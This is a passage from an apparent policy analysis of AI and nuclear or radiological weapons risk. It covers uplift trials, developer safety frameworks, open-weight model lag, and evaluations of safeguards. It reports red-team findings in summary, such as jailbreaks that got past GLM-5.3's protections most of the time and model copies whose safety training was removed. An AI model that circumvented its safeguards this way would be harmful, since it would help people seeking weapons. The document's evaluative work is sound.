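Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The groups in its results table total 531 people, four more than the stated total. It also gives the number of experts as 67 in one place but elsewhere lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, or 78 in all. That difference would disappear if the 11 radiological experts and the 11 nuclear experts were the same people, and the paper says these two panels largely overlapped. These discrepancies are too small to change the results. A table of earlier studies describes the trial as randomized, but the description of the method mentions only an effort to balance the groups by experience with language models. Whether assignment was random matters more than the miscounts, because it affects how confidently differences between groups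 can be attributed to the model.

The model's age is another limitation. If it was Nova 2.0 Lite, it dates from late 2025. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon was winding down most of the Nova family to concentrate on one new frontier model. The finding that beginners gained little on a nuclear scenario may still hold for stronger models, particularly if lack of physical access is what stops beginners, but the trial cannot show that it does.

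### How little other evidence there is

Amazon's previous report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), contained no human evidence on nuclear risk. For that report, Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each answer. Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological threats.

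Amazon calls this kind of work an "uplift study", but it had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift. The automated tests in the report were also almost entirely about biology and chemistry, yet the report declared Premier safe for release with respect to CBRN weapons as a whole. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, outside specialists did test Premier on chemical, biological and nuclear threat scenarios, and Amazon used their findings to improve the model, but the report gives no results from those tests. The later trial was a large improvement on this work.

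Other developers have published even less on the subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven large developers as of July 2025, Anthropic's trial on acquiring biological weapons. It leaves out Meta's Llama 3 trial from a year earlier, perhaps because the list covered only newer models. Anthropic's groups had 8 to 10 people each, about a fifth the size of the groups in the nuclear part of Amazon's trial.

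Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of them wholly or mainly about biology. The other, a 2024 trial by Anthropic, divided 30 experts into three groups to test Claude 3 on a mixture of CBRN topics and found no significant uplift. The list gives one result for all the topics combined, so it does not show whether the model helped more with some weapon types than with others. With ten people per group, the trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

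## Why do large AI developers rate the nuclear risk differently?

Amazon tests its models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI studies nuclear risk but has set no capability threshold for it, and Anthropic removed nuclear risk from its main safety policy in February 2026. These positions reflect decisions about which dangers deserve a threshold that can delay a release, more than estimates of the danger itself. The companies disagree partly about facts that better tests could establish and partly about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster.

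### What the policies cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon differ in how they treat nuclear weapons.

OpenAI (2023) first put all four types of CBRN weapon in one category. A model would rate High if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create such a weapon. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated High with its safeguards on. Even then, OpenAI was especially worried about biological and chemical weapons because their materials are easier to get.

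In April 2025 the company split the group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps biological and chemical weapons as a *tracked category*, with thresholds that require safeguards before release. It makes nuclear and radiological weapons a *research category*, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI explained that building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialized equipment. It added that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

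The change also reduces what OpenAI has committed to publish. It promises to publish capability tests for tracked categories with each major release, but for research categories only to share summaries of its findings "where feasible", so it no longer has to report a nuclear test like the one it ran on o1.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework puts nuclear weapons back under the CBRN heading, but it repeats OpenAI's 2025 reasons almost word for word and sets no separate nuclear levels. The upper two of its three CBRN capability tiers are defined in terms of biological and chemical weapons, and the lowest covers minimal or minor help. A model that gave a beginner major help with a nuclear weapon would therefore not fit any of the tiers.

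Anthropic's thresholds also used to cover all four weapon types. In March 2025 the company added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of "moderately resourced" states, which are among the actors that have the most to gain from AI. It then rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in February, has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and so does the July version.

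Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company did not explain the removal and suggest that it may have come to think nuclear and radiological risks unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. The policy's high bar for severity may be part of the reason. Anthropic gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk, and its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. A single crude nuclear bomb would probably kill fewer people. But Anthropic kept a threshold for existing chemical weapons, even though a chemical attack would rarely kill as many people as a nuclear explosion, so severity can't be the whole explanation, and ease of access presumably mattered too.

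Anthropic still guards against nuclear misuse. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company already runs its nuclear classifier on conversations with Claude. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before a Californian law took effect in January 2026, also covers radiological and nuclear threats. When announcing the framework, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, Anthropic removed the nuclear threshold from its voluntary policy. In a way this supports its point, since the framework, which the law required, still covers nuclear threats.

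Anthropic's risk reports follow the voluntary policy. The February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses sabotage by AI systems, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological threat. The August report covers misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes these as its priorities, so leaving out nuclear weapons does not mean it found the nuclear risk to be low.

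Amazon's policy has a single threshold for all four weapon types. Amazon's trial found material uplift only for radiological weapons, which have no threshold of their own in OpenAI's framework or Anthropic's voluntary policy.

### OpenAI's five criteria and the nuclear case

Of the large AI developers, OpenAI has explained most clearly how it chooses which risks to track. A risk must meet all five of its criteria. OpenAI's framework does not apply them one by one to nuclear weapons, so the answers in this table are an attempt to do that.

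| Criterion | What it asks | Nuclear explosion | Radiological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Is there an identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm? | Yes, for example through help with a theft | Only in extreme cases |
| Measurable | Can tests closely track the potential for that harm? | Only partly, outside classified settings | Largely |
| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage? | Yes | Usually not |
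| Net new | Was the outcome out of reach for this actor, at this scale and cost, with the tools of 2021? | Depends on the actor | Mostly not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Is the harm immediate, or impossible to prevent once the event has happened? | Yes | Partly, since cleanup is slow but possible |

The risk of a nuclear explosion has the most trouble meeting the measurability criterion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations", and there are no such public evaluations for nuclear weapons. But measurability depends on the evaluators' access as well as on the danger. If the government gave OpenAI's testers security clearances, the risk could move closer to being tracked without any change in the model. Biological tests are also incomplete, because they can't include releasing a beginner's pathogen to see whether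 it works. OpenAI therefore has to show that nuclear tests are much worse than biological ones. It has a fair case, since outside experts can at least check answers about biology.

Whether the harm is net new depends on the attacker. It would not be net new if the attacker were a sophisticated group that could make a crude weapon without AI once it had the material, but it would be if AI enabled a group that could not otherwise have made one. OpenAI has not said which kind of attacker it had in mind.

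The main reason radiological weapons don't qualify for their own tier is that the harm is too small. OpenAI's stated reasons hardly apply to them, since they need no fissile material and the relevant knowledge is much less secret. OpenAI calls them a "related but distinct" risk, but it moved them together with nuclear weapons and gave no separate explanation. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses a much lower bar, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A bad radiological attack could meet that definition, which weakens the case for leaving such weapons without their own tier.

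### Is knowledge a real barrier?

OpenAI and many nuclear specialists both expect AI to add fairly little to the risk, but for different reasons. OpenAI treats expertise as a major barrier alongside the physical ones, while Bunn and Wier thought that a capable group lacked mainly the material. Models keep getting better at supplying expertise, but they can't supply plutonium. If expertise is a large part of the barrier, AI may gradually weaken it, and an assessment that the risk was low in 2025 may no longer hold in 2027. Better models would matter much less if the barrier is nearly all material.

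The best argument for OpenAI's view is Khlaaf's, that secret knowledge is not in a model's training data. That argument has become weaker as models have become better at working things out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test on unpublished biological data, so the model could not have remembered the answers. It had to find patterns in a set of measurements and use them to propose new molecular sequences, and on average it scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists. But the testers gave it the measurements it needed, and a terrorist is unlikely to have results from nuclear weapons tests to give a model. The biological result therefore shows that a model can go beyond its training data, but not that it can do so without any experimental data.

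People who think getting nuclear material is nearly the only barrier can reply that all of this concerns design, which was never the main problem. That argument is persuasive when applied to groups with skilled members, but less so for other groups, because technical difficulty was part of the reason even Aum Shinrikyo failed.

Evidence could largely settle this disagreement, and the most useful evidence would come from an uplift trial with people of different skill levels and graders with security clearance. If the model helped beginners a great deal but left them unable to obtain nuclear material, the specialists' view would look better. If it removed obstacles that experts had thought only years of practice could remove, OpenAI's explanation would need revising. Either result would apply mainly to the model in the trial, and researchers would have to check it again on stronger models.

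### How much should an unlikely catastrophe count?

A rough calculation shows why biological weapons come first on so many lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds the following risks each year:

- a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, or 100 expected deaths
- a 1 in 100,000 chance of a nuclear explosion that kills 100,000 people, or 1 expected death
- a 1 in 100 chance of a chemical attack that kills 50 people, or 0.5 expected deaths

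The pandemic would still matter most if the guess about nuclear weapons were ten times too low. But the ranking of nuclear and chemical weapons is sensitive to that guess. Chemical weapons would matter five times as much as nuclear ones if the true nuclear chance were a tenth of the guess, but only a twentieth as much if it were ten times the guess. This kind of reasoning therefore supports putting biology first, but it does not clearly support OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to keep thresholds for chemical weapons and have none for nuclear ones.

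Supporters of a nuclear threshold can point to how OpenAI sets its other priorities. The company prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and nuclear research over radiological research for the same reason. It also accepts that a new kind of severe risk may call for significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened. If OpenAI bases those priorities on severity, it seems odd that it ranks nuclear weapons below chemical weapons.

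Severity alone can't decide which risks get their own threshold, because people can always imagine a worse disaster with a smaller chance. A company that set a threshold for every such scenario would spend its time on speculation. Access to nuclear material is a sensible way to limit the list, and OpenAI was already using it in 2023. But this argument assumes that the chance is known to be tiny, when experts disagreed widely about the chance of nuclear terrorism even before AI, and nobody has measured how much AI adds to it.

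Better evidence could narrow the range, but some disagreement would remain because it is partly about values. Two people may agree that a nuclear attack and a series of smaller attacks would kill the same number of people on average, but disagree about which is worse. One may give the nuclear attack extra weight because they fear it would lead to war, panic or the collapse of a government, while the other counts each death equally and thinks those later effects are too uncertain to include. Whether to define severe harm as 50 deaths or thousands is also a value judgment.

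### Does untested mean safe?

In practice, a risk is easier to overlook when it has no threshold. OpenAI does not say that being unable to fully test its models shows they are safe, but critics can fairly ask why knowing less about a risk should make it easier to overlook.

Both companies take the opposite approach in biology. Anthropic raised its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop CBRN weapons. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. If nobody can fully study nuclear risk outside a classified setting, a company without access to one can't fully rule it out. Applying the same rule to nuclear risk would seem to require stronger safeguards, or at least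 a threshold.

The companies can reasonably answer that nobody can rule out everything, so a precautionary rule needs some positive sign of danger before it applies. There were such signs in biology, where models' scores on dangerous-capability tests kept rising. Nuclear weapons also require material that is difficult to get, which is a reason for confidence that does not depend on testing the model. Both companies have safeguards anyway. OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do, while Anthropic has its classifier.

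This answer justifies a low estimate of the risk better than it justifies having no threshold. A threshold commits a company to a response before it gets an awkward result close to a planned release. OpenAI says it might respond to nuclear capability by raising its safeguards in consultation with the US government. It defines the worrying ability broadly, to include speeding up "access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected", but it does not say what test result would show that a model has it. The definition covers getting hold of a weapon without being noticed. Evaluators can partly study this without weapons secrets, as Amazon did, so the difficulty of studying weapon design is a poor reason to leave the rest untested.

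Some of the missing evidence may already exist. When NNSA tested Claude, Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. That would help specialists, but the public still can't tell whether Anthropic later dropped its nuclear threshold because of reassuring results or for some other reason.

More testing could show whether a particular model is dangerous, but people who agree on the results could still disagree about whether a company should restrict a model before the tests are done. Restricting it until it is proven safe hinders nuclear engineers and doctors who ask legitimate questions, while waiting for proof of danger avoids this but accepts more risk.

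### Does the focus on pandemics leave other weapons under-examined?

There is good evidence that AI developers give biology most of their attention. The chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists five automated tests, all biological. The company did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons for that model, although it kept monitoring for chemical misuse and blocking the most dangerous requests. Anthropic limited its testing partly because Opus 5 was not its most capable model. For the more capable Fable 5.1, it also used expert red-teaming and uplift trials, but the two weapons thresholds were again chemical and biological. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category. Even a weapon grouped with biological weapons may therefore get few tests of its own.

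Anthropic has said that biological weapons were a major initial focus because of their potential consequences. This is the best argument for the imbalance. A pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released, and the equipment is easier to find than plutonium. Experts and testing time are also scarce, so adding more categories could mean handling all of them badly. Even the safeguards for the top priority have had serious lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one lasted eleven months. A company that struggles to protect against its main concern may be right not to add several more.

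Critics can agree that biology should get the most attention and still object to the other weapons getting almost none. Developers usually learn more from the first competent test of a neglected subject than from another test of a familiar one. Amazon, for example, would have missed the radiological problem it found in its trial if it had tested only biology. That one borderline result does not prove that the neglected weapons are more dangerous than biological ones, but it is a good reason not to treat biology tests as a substitute for testing the others.

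More trials could show whether that finding was a fluke. A radiological trial is the obvious first choice because organizers would need far less classified knowledge than for a trial on weapon design, and other companies could copy much of Amazon's method. How a company divides the remaining effort depends partly on its values. A company that wants to prevent the most expected deaths may put nearly everything into biology, while one that fears surprises will fund some tests even where it expects to find nothing.

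## Are less-known AI companies a greater danger than well-known ones?

Less-known AI companies seem to take fewer precautions on average, but no public evidence shows that any of their models would make nuclear harm easier to cause. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anybody has tested their models on nuclear questions. Most of the evidence concerns hacking and biology, and it suggests that how well known a company is matters less than what its model can do and how often the model refuses to help.

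### The case for worrying more

Safety work takes money and people. A well-known developer can pay outside specialists to test a model, run a trial with hundreds of participants, and employ investigators to look for misuse. A company with a small staff may have nobody who would recognize a worrying answer about nuclear material, and is unlikely to have access to classified testing. If it also publishes few evaluations, outsiders can't easily catch what it missed.

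Less-known companies probably also monitor their users less. Anthropic found the missile cell in northern Yemen because it had people looking for such accounts. A company without such a team might have kept serving the cell without knowing it.

Many less-known developers also release their models' weights, which helps them win users who would otherwise pay a well-known competitor. They can't monitor or recall the copies that people download.

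These reasons do not apply equally to every little-known company. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published by the US government's AI testing center under its earlier name, CAISI, reports that Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 but a stock market value of $65 billion by July 2026. A company worth that much could afford a nuclear uplift trial, so a lack of money would not explain why it had not run one.

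### The case for worrying less

Defenders of less-known companies can argue that these companies' models are usually less capable than the leading ones, so anyone seeking the best technical help has little reason to choose them. The models also have fewer users, which should mean fewer dangerous users. And if a model gives no nuclear uplift, weak safeguards don't make it a nuclear danger.

The point about uplift is the strongest because it is true by definition, but someone still has to establish that the model gives no uplift, and a company that does little testing is badly placed to do so. The point about users is weaker because ordinary customers choose a model for its price or quality, while someone planning a crime may look for the one least likely to refuse or report them.

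### Harm needs both capability and willingness

A model can contribute to harm only if it is able to help and answers instead of refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group planning a nuclear theft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and that help from a capable model would raise this to 3 in 1,000. Suppose also that a well-guarded model refuses the group 95 percent of the time and a poorly guarded one 10 percent of the time. The table gives the average increase in the group's chance of success for four imaginary developers.

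| | Well guarded | Poorly guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of nuclear uplift | Harrow: 0.1 in 1,000 | Pell: 1.8 in 1,000 |
| Not capable of it | Linden: no increase | Quince: no increase |

Pell adds eighteen times as much risk as Harrow, although their models contain the same amount of knowledge. Quince adds nothing to nuclear risk, although it would do terribly in a test of refusals and a journalist could easily present it as the most reckless of the four. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, makes a similar point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk."

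However, if Quince releases a more capable model without improving its safeguards, it will be in the same position as Pell is now. Weak safeguards on a harmless model are therefore some evidence of future danger, though not of present danger.

The table doesn't account for how well known each company is. Suppose twenty such groups use the well-known Harrow and one uses the obscure Pell. Harrow then adds 0.002 expected successful thefts (20 × 0.0001) and Pell adds 0.0018, so Pell's obscurity roughly offsets its poor safeguards. But if five of Harrow's twenty groups learn that Pell rarely refuses and switch to it, Harrow's figure falls to 0.0015 and Pell's rises to 0.0108. The total more than triples, even though neither model has changed. The argument that an obscure model poses little danger because few people use it therefore depends on the assumption that dangerous people choose models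 the way everyone else does.

### When a weaker model follows a stronger one

It is tempting to think that a weaker model adds no risk once a stronger one is available. This holds only if people can get the stronger model's help. Suppose that Harrow's model is the only one available, and that a new company then releases the weights of a weaker model. The weaker model raises the group's chance of success to 2 in 1,000 instead of 3, but it never refuses. A group that Harrow's model turns away can now use it instead:

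with Harrow's model only: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1 in 1,000

with both models: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05 in 1,000

The marginal risk of the weaker model is 0.95 in 1,000, more than nine times what Harrow's stronger model added. The weaker model would have added no risk if Harrow's model had never refused, because the group would already have had a 3 in 1,000 chance. It would also have added none if another company had already released an equally good open-weight model. A weaker, unguarded model therefore adds more risk when the leading companies guard their models better, provided it is good enough to give any uplift.

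The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes a comparable estimate for biological weapons. Its guess is that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which only well-guarded hosted models had that ability. Most of these deaths come from a rise of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. If the yearly chance of a nuclear explosion that killed 100,000 people rose by 0.1 percentage points, that would add about 100 expected deaths a year. Measured by expected deaths, the case against releasing such models' weights therefore rests almost entirely on biological risk.

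The author thinks the benefits of releasing open weights probably outweigh the estimated deaths, and does not conclude that people should campaign against these releases. Open weights let outside researchers study AI safety more freely and make the public more aware of what AI can do, which the author thinks reduces the chance of a later, larger disaster in which people lose control of AI. Someone who thinks that disaster unlikely would reach a different conclusion from the same estimate.

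### How far behind open-weight models are

How long a company stays in Quince's position depends partly on how fast it catches up. The best public estimates of this speed are for open-weight models, which only partly overlap with models from less-known companies.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

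*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, measured only hacking ability. It found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI had found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

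| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
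| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The estimates differ in what they measure and when, so they don't show a trend. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the model was 64 days behind, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. The figures also describe only the leaders, and most less-known companies are further behind. Amazon, one of the best-known companies in the world, has released an open-weight model that trails Moonshot's by about three months. The comparison is with models that the public can use, so the gap to the leading laboratories' private models is probably larger.

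None of these estimates measures nuclear knowledge, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the skill. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a benchmark of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 57 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On a set of graduate-level science questions that includes physics, the scores were 91 and 93 percent. Both models may be near the top of what that test can measure, so their close scores do not show that they know equally much. Still, the nuclear knowledge tests described earlier look more like the science questions than the hacking benchmark, so any lag in nuclear knowledge could well be shorter than the estimated lag in hacking.

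The lag gives governments and companies some warning of what people will soon be able to download, but only if somebody tests the leading models quickly. Amazon's nuclear-scenario trial probably tested a model from late 2025, and the detailed results came out in July 2026. By then, open-weight developers had had roughly as much time to catch up as the longest lag estimated in the table.

### What tests of their safeguards have found

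Most published tests of less-known companies' safeguards concern Chinese models. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded the biological answers for completeness and detail, not accuracy, so they are evidence that the model will answer such questions but not that its answers are useful. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for the model.

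SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and reported, according to The Next Web, that it refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI, which set different tasks, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking questions. A refusal rate depends as much on the questions as on the model, so a rate for biology or hacking is weak evidence of how the same model would respond to a question about nuclear security.

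According to The Decoder, a technology news site, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also failed to stop it from helping with hacking. They found it more capable at hacking than GLM-5.2, though well behind the leading American models.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay shows that a less-known company can recognize a danger and act on it, but it may not have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards".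 Their tests got past its protections between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude. Their report comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it deserves some caution. But its criticism resembles what CAISI and SaferAI had found for the previous version.

According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 US Government Accountability Office report on covert tests, the safeguards of four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) can fail too.

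None of these tests of Chinese models covered nuclear subjects. The results support the view that several less-known companies guard their models less well, at least in hacking and biology. In the table of invented developers, Z.ai and Moonshot would be on the poorly guarded side, but the tests do not show which row they belong in for nuclear risk.

### How reviewers grade the companies

A company's general safety practice is separate from how one model behaves. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

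The top three are among the most famous developers, which fits the case for worrying more about less-known ones. But fame and money evidently do not guarantee good practice, since xAI, which is well known and was founded by one of the world's richest people, ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba.

The grades for risk assessment are more relevant here because that category includes tests for dangerous capabilities and uplift trials with people. All four companies from outside the United States and Britain failed it, and xAI got a D-. The institute describes poor safety as a global problem, not a regional one. That is a fair reading of the overall grades, since an American, a Chinese and a French company all failed, but the risk assessment grades divide more by region. It is therefore hard to tell whether Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral got low grades because they are less known, because of the rules and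 expectations in their own countries, or for some other reason.

A company's grade also falls if it discloses little about its safety work. The reviewers relied on published material and a voluntary survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Z.ai did answer, and the Future of Life Institute considers it more transparent than its Chinese peers. A company that tested its models carefully but told nobody would look much the same to the reviewers as one that did no testing. It is reasonable to mark a company down for keeping its tests secret, since outsiders cannot rely on them, but a low grade does not prove that its models are dangerous.

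The institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and it urges Mistral to publish a full one. It did not grade Moonshot or the Canadian developer Cohere. But some less-known companies have published such policies. METR's list of twelve companies with policies on severe risks includes Cohere, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

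None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about nuclear risk. Adding one might reduce the well-known companies' lead, since neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's main safety policy has a nuclear threshold. But both have described other nuclear safeguards, and neither Z.ai nor Mistral seems to have published anything comparable.

### A comparison of 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, has made the broadest comparison of how models respond to requests terrorists might make. In a 2026 pilot, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The developers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as well as Mistral, Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 terrorist misuses of AI that the organization had listed. Testers put each request to a model once, without follow-up, which is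 an easy test for the safeguards. To judge whether a response gave uplift, the organization compared it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time.

About a third of all responses from the 27 models gave meaningful help by that standard. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests, and in another 15 percent of cases they warned about the danger and then supplied the content anyway. Two of the models were copies whose safety training other people had removed. They complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests, so the average for models as their developers released them would be somewhat lower.

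The companies' safety rankings did not match how well known they were. Claude ranked safest along with Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and China's MiniMax was close behind. Few people outside the industry have heard of Falcon3 or MiniMax, yet both finished ahead of models from much better-known developers. This is probably the best public evidence against treating less-known companies as a single group. However, a weak model can appear safe because its answers are useless, so a good result in such a test does not always mean that the developer built good safeguards.

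The pilot puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category with explosives. In that category, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one response that went beyond what the web searches found, and nine gave accurate, usable content. The example the organization describes concerns explosives, and these figures don't show whether any model gave nuclear help.

The models also refused far more of the requests about explosives than of those about planning and avoiding detection, a result that may matter more for nuclear security. Developers appear to have guarded best against the questions they expected. Nuclear experts expect AI to help most with choosing a target and preparing, and requests for that help may not look like requests about weapons. But the pilot was not an uplift trial, because no one used the responses to do anything.

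### Is there any sign of nuclear uplift?

Casper and colleagues' *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Including distributors is useful because a comparison of developers alone leaves out their effect on risk. An open-weight model may pass through a hosting site and a company that runs it for customers before it reaches a user, and each could make it more or less dangerous.

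However, the predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, not nuclear ones. Casper and colleagues chose those three by following the developers and government institutes that now treat such attacks as a credible concern. People who fear a nuclear attack aided by a less-known company's model therefore cannot cite the paper for support, although it does not show that such an attack is impossible.

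The closest thing to a positive finding concerns Amazon, one of the best-known companies in the world. Its trial found material uplift for radiological weapons but none for its nuclear scenario. If the model was Nova 2.0 Lite, today's best open-weight models are almost certainly more capable in general. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the best public model of early September 2026. Kimi or another open-weight model may well give beginners similar help with radiological plans, but nobody seems to have published a trial that tests this. The inference is much weaker for a nuclear explosion, because Amazon's trial found no uplift there.

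Most less-known companies have published no comparable trial, so the lack of bad results may mean that their models are harmless or that nobody has checked. Some of these companies would also find it harder to act on a bad result. Amazon could update the filters on its own service, but a company that releases an open-weight model cannot add filters to the copies that people run elsewhere.

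## Does the size of a model show how dangerous it is?

A model's size gives a rough idea of what it can do, but is a poor guide to how much it would help somebody cause nuclear harm. "Size" can mean the number of parameters or the amount of computing used to train the model, and the two do not always increase together. A model can also become more capable while both stay the same.

### Parameters, training compute and capability

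A model's *parameter count* largely determines how much memory a machine needs to run it. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Measured capability* is how well the finished model does on tests. For ordinary language models, a common approximation connects parameters and compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

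A token is a word or part of a word. By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, while training one with 30 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^25. The smaller model needs more compute because it is trained on four times as much text. A developer may still prefer it because it will be cheaper to run for customers.

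The table shows how several common changes affect each measure.

| Change | Parameters | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training text | Same | Up | Usually up |
| Extra parameters, with only some active for each token | Up | About the same | Usually up |
| Better training text | Same | Same | Up |
| Training on a larger model's outputs | Same | About the same, leaving out the larger model's own training | Up |
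| Extra training on one subject | Same | Slightly up | Up in that subject |
| Longer reasoning before answering | Same | Little or no change | Up |
| A search engine or other tools | Same | Little or no change | Up |

Learning from a larger model's outputs is called *distillation*. Extra training on one subject, a form of *fine-tuning*, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Longer reasoning means the model works through more intermediate steps, or tries several answers and picks one. As an illustration rather than a measurement, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length.

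Tools may matter most for nuclear security. The experts who met in Vienna feared that a model would connect scattered public documents, and a small model that can search for those documents may do this better than a large one that can't.

### Why laws count training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when the model can't yet be tested. Outsiders can also check the figure, for instance against a cloud provider's records, without learning how the model works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, adds that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Compute also costs money, so a threshold based on it mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply.

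The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari lists that figure as still in force in September 2026. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning the developer does later. Its definition of these models doesn't mention the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs the developer used for distillation.

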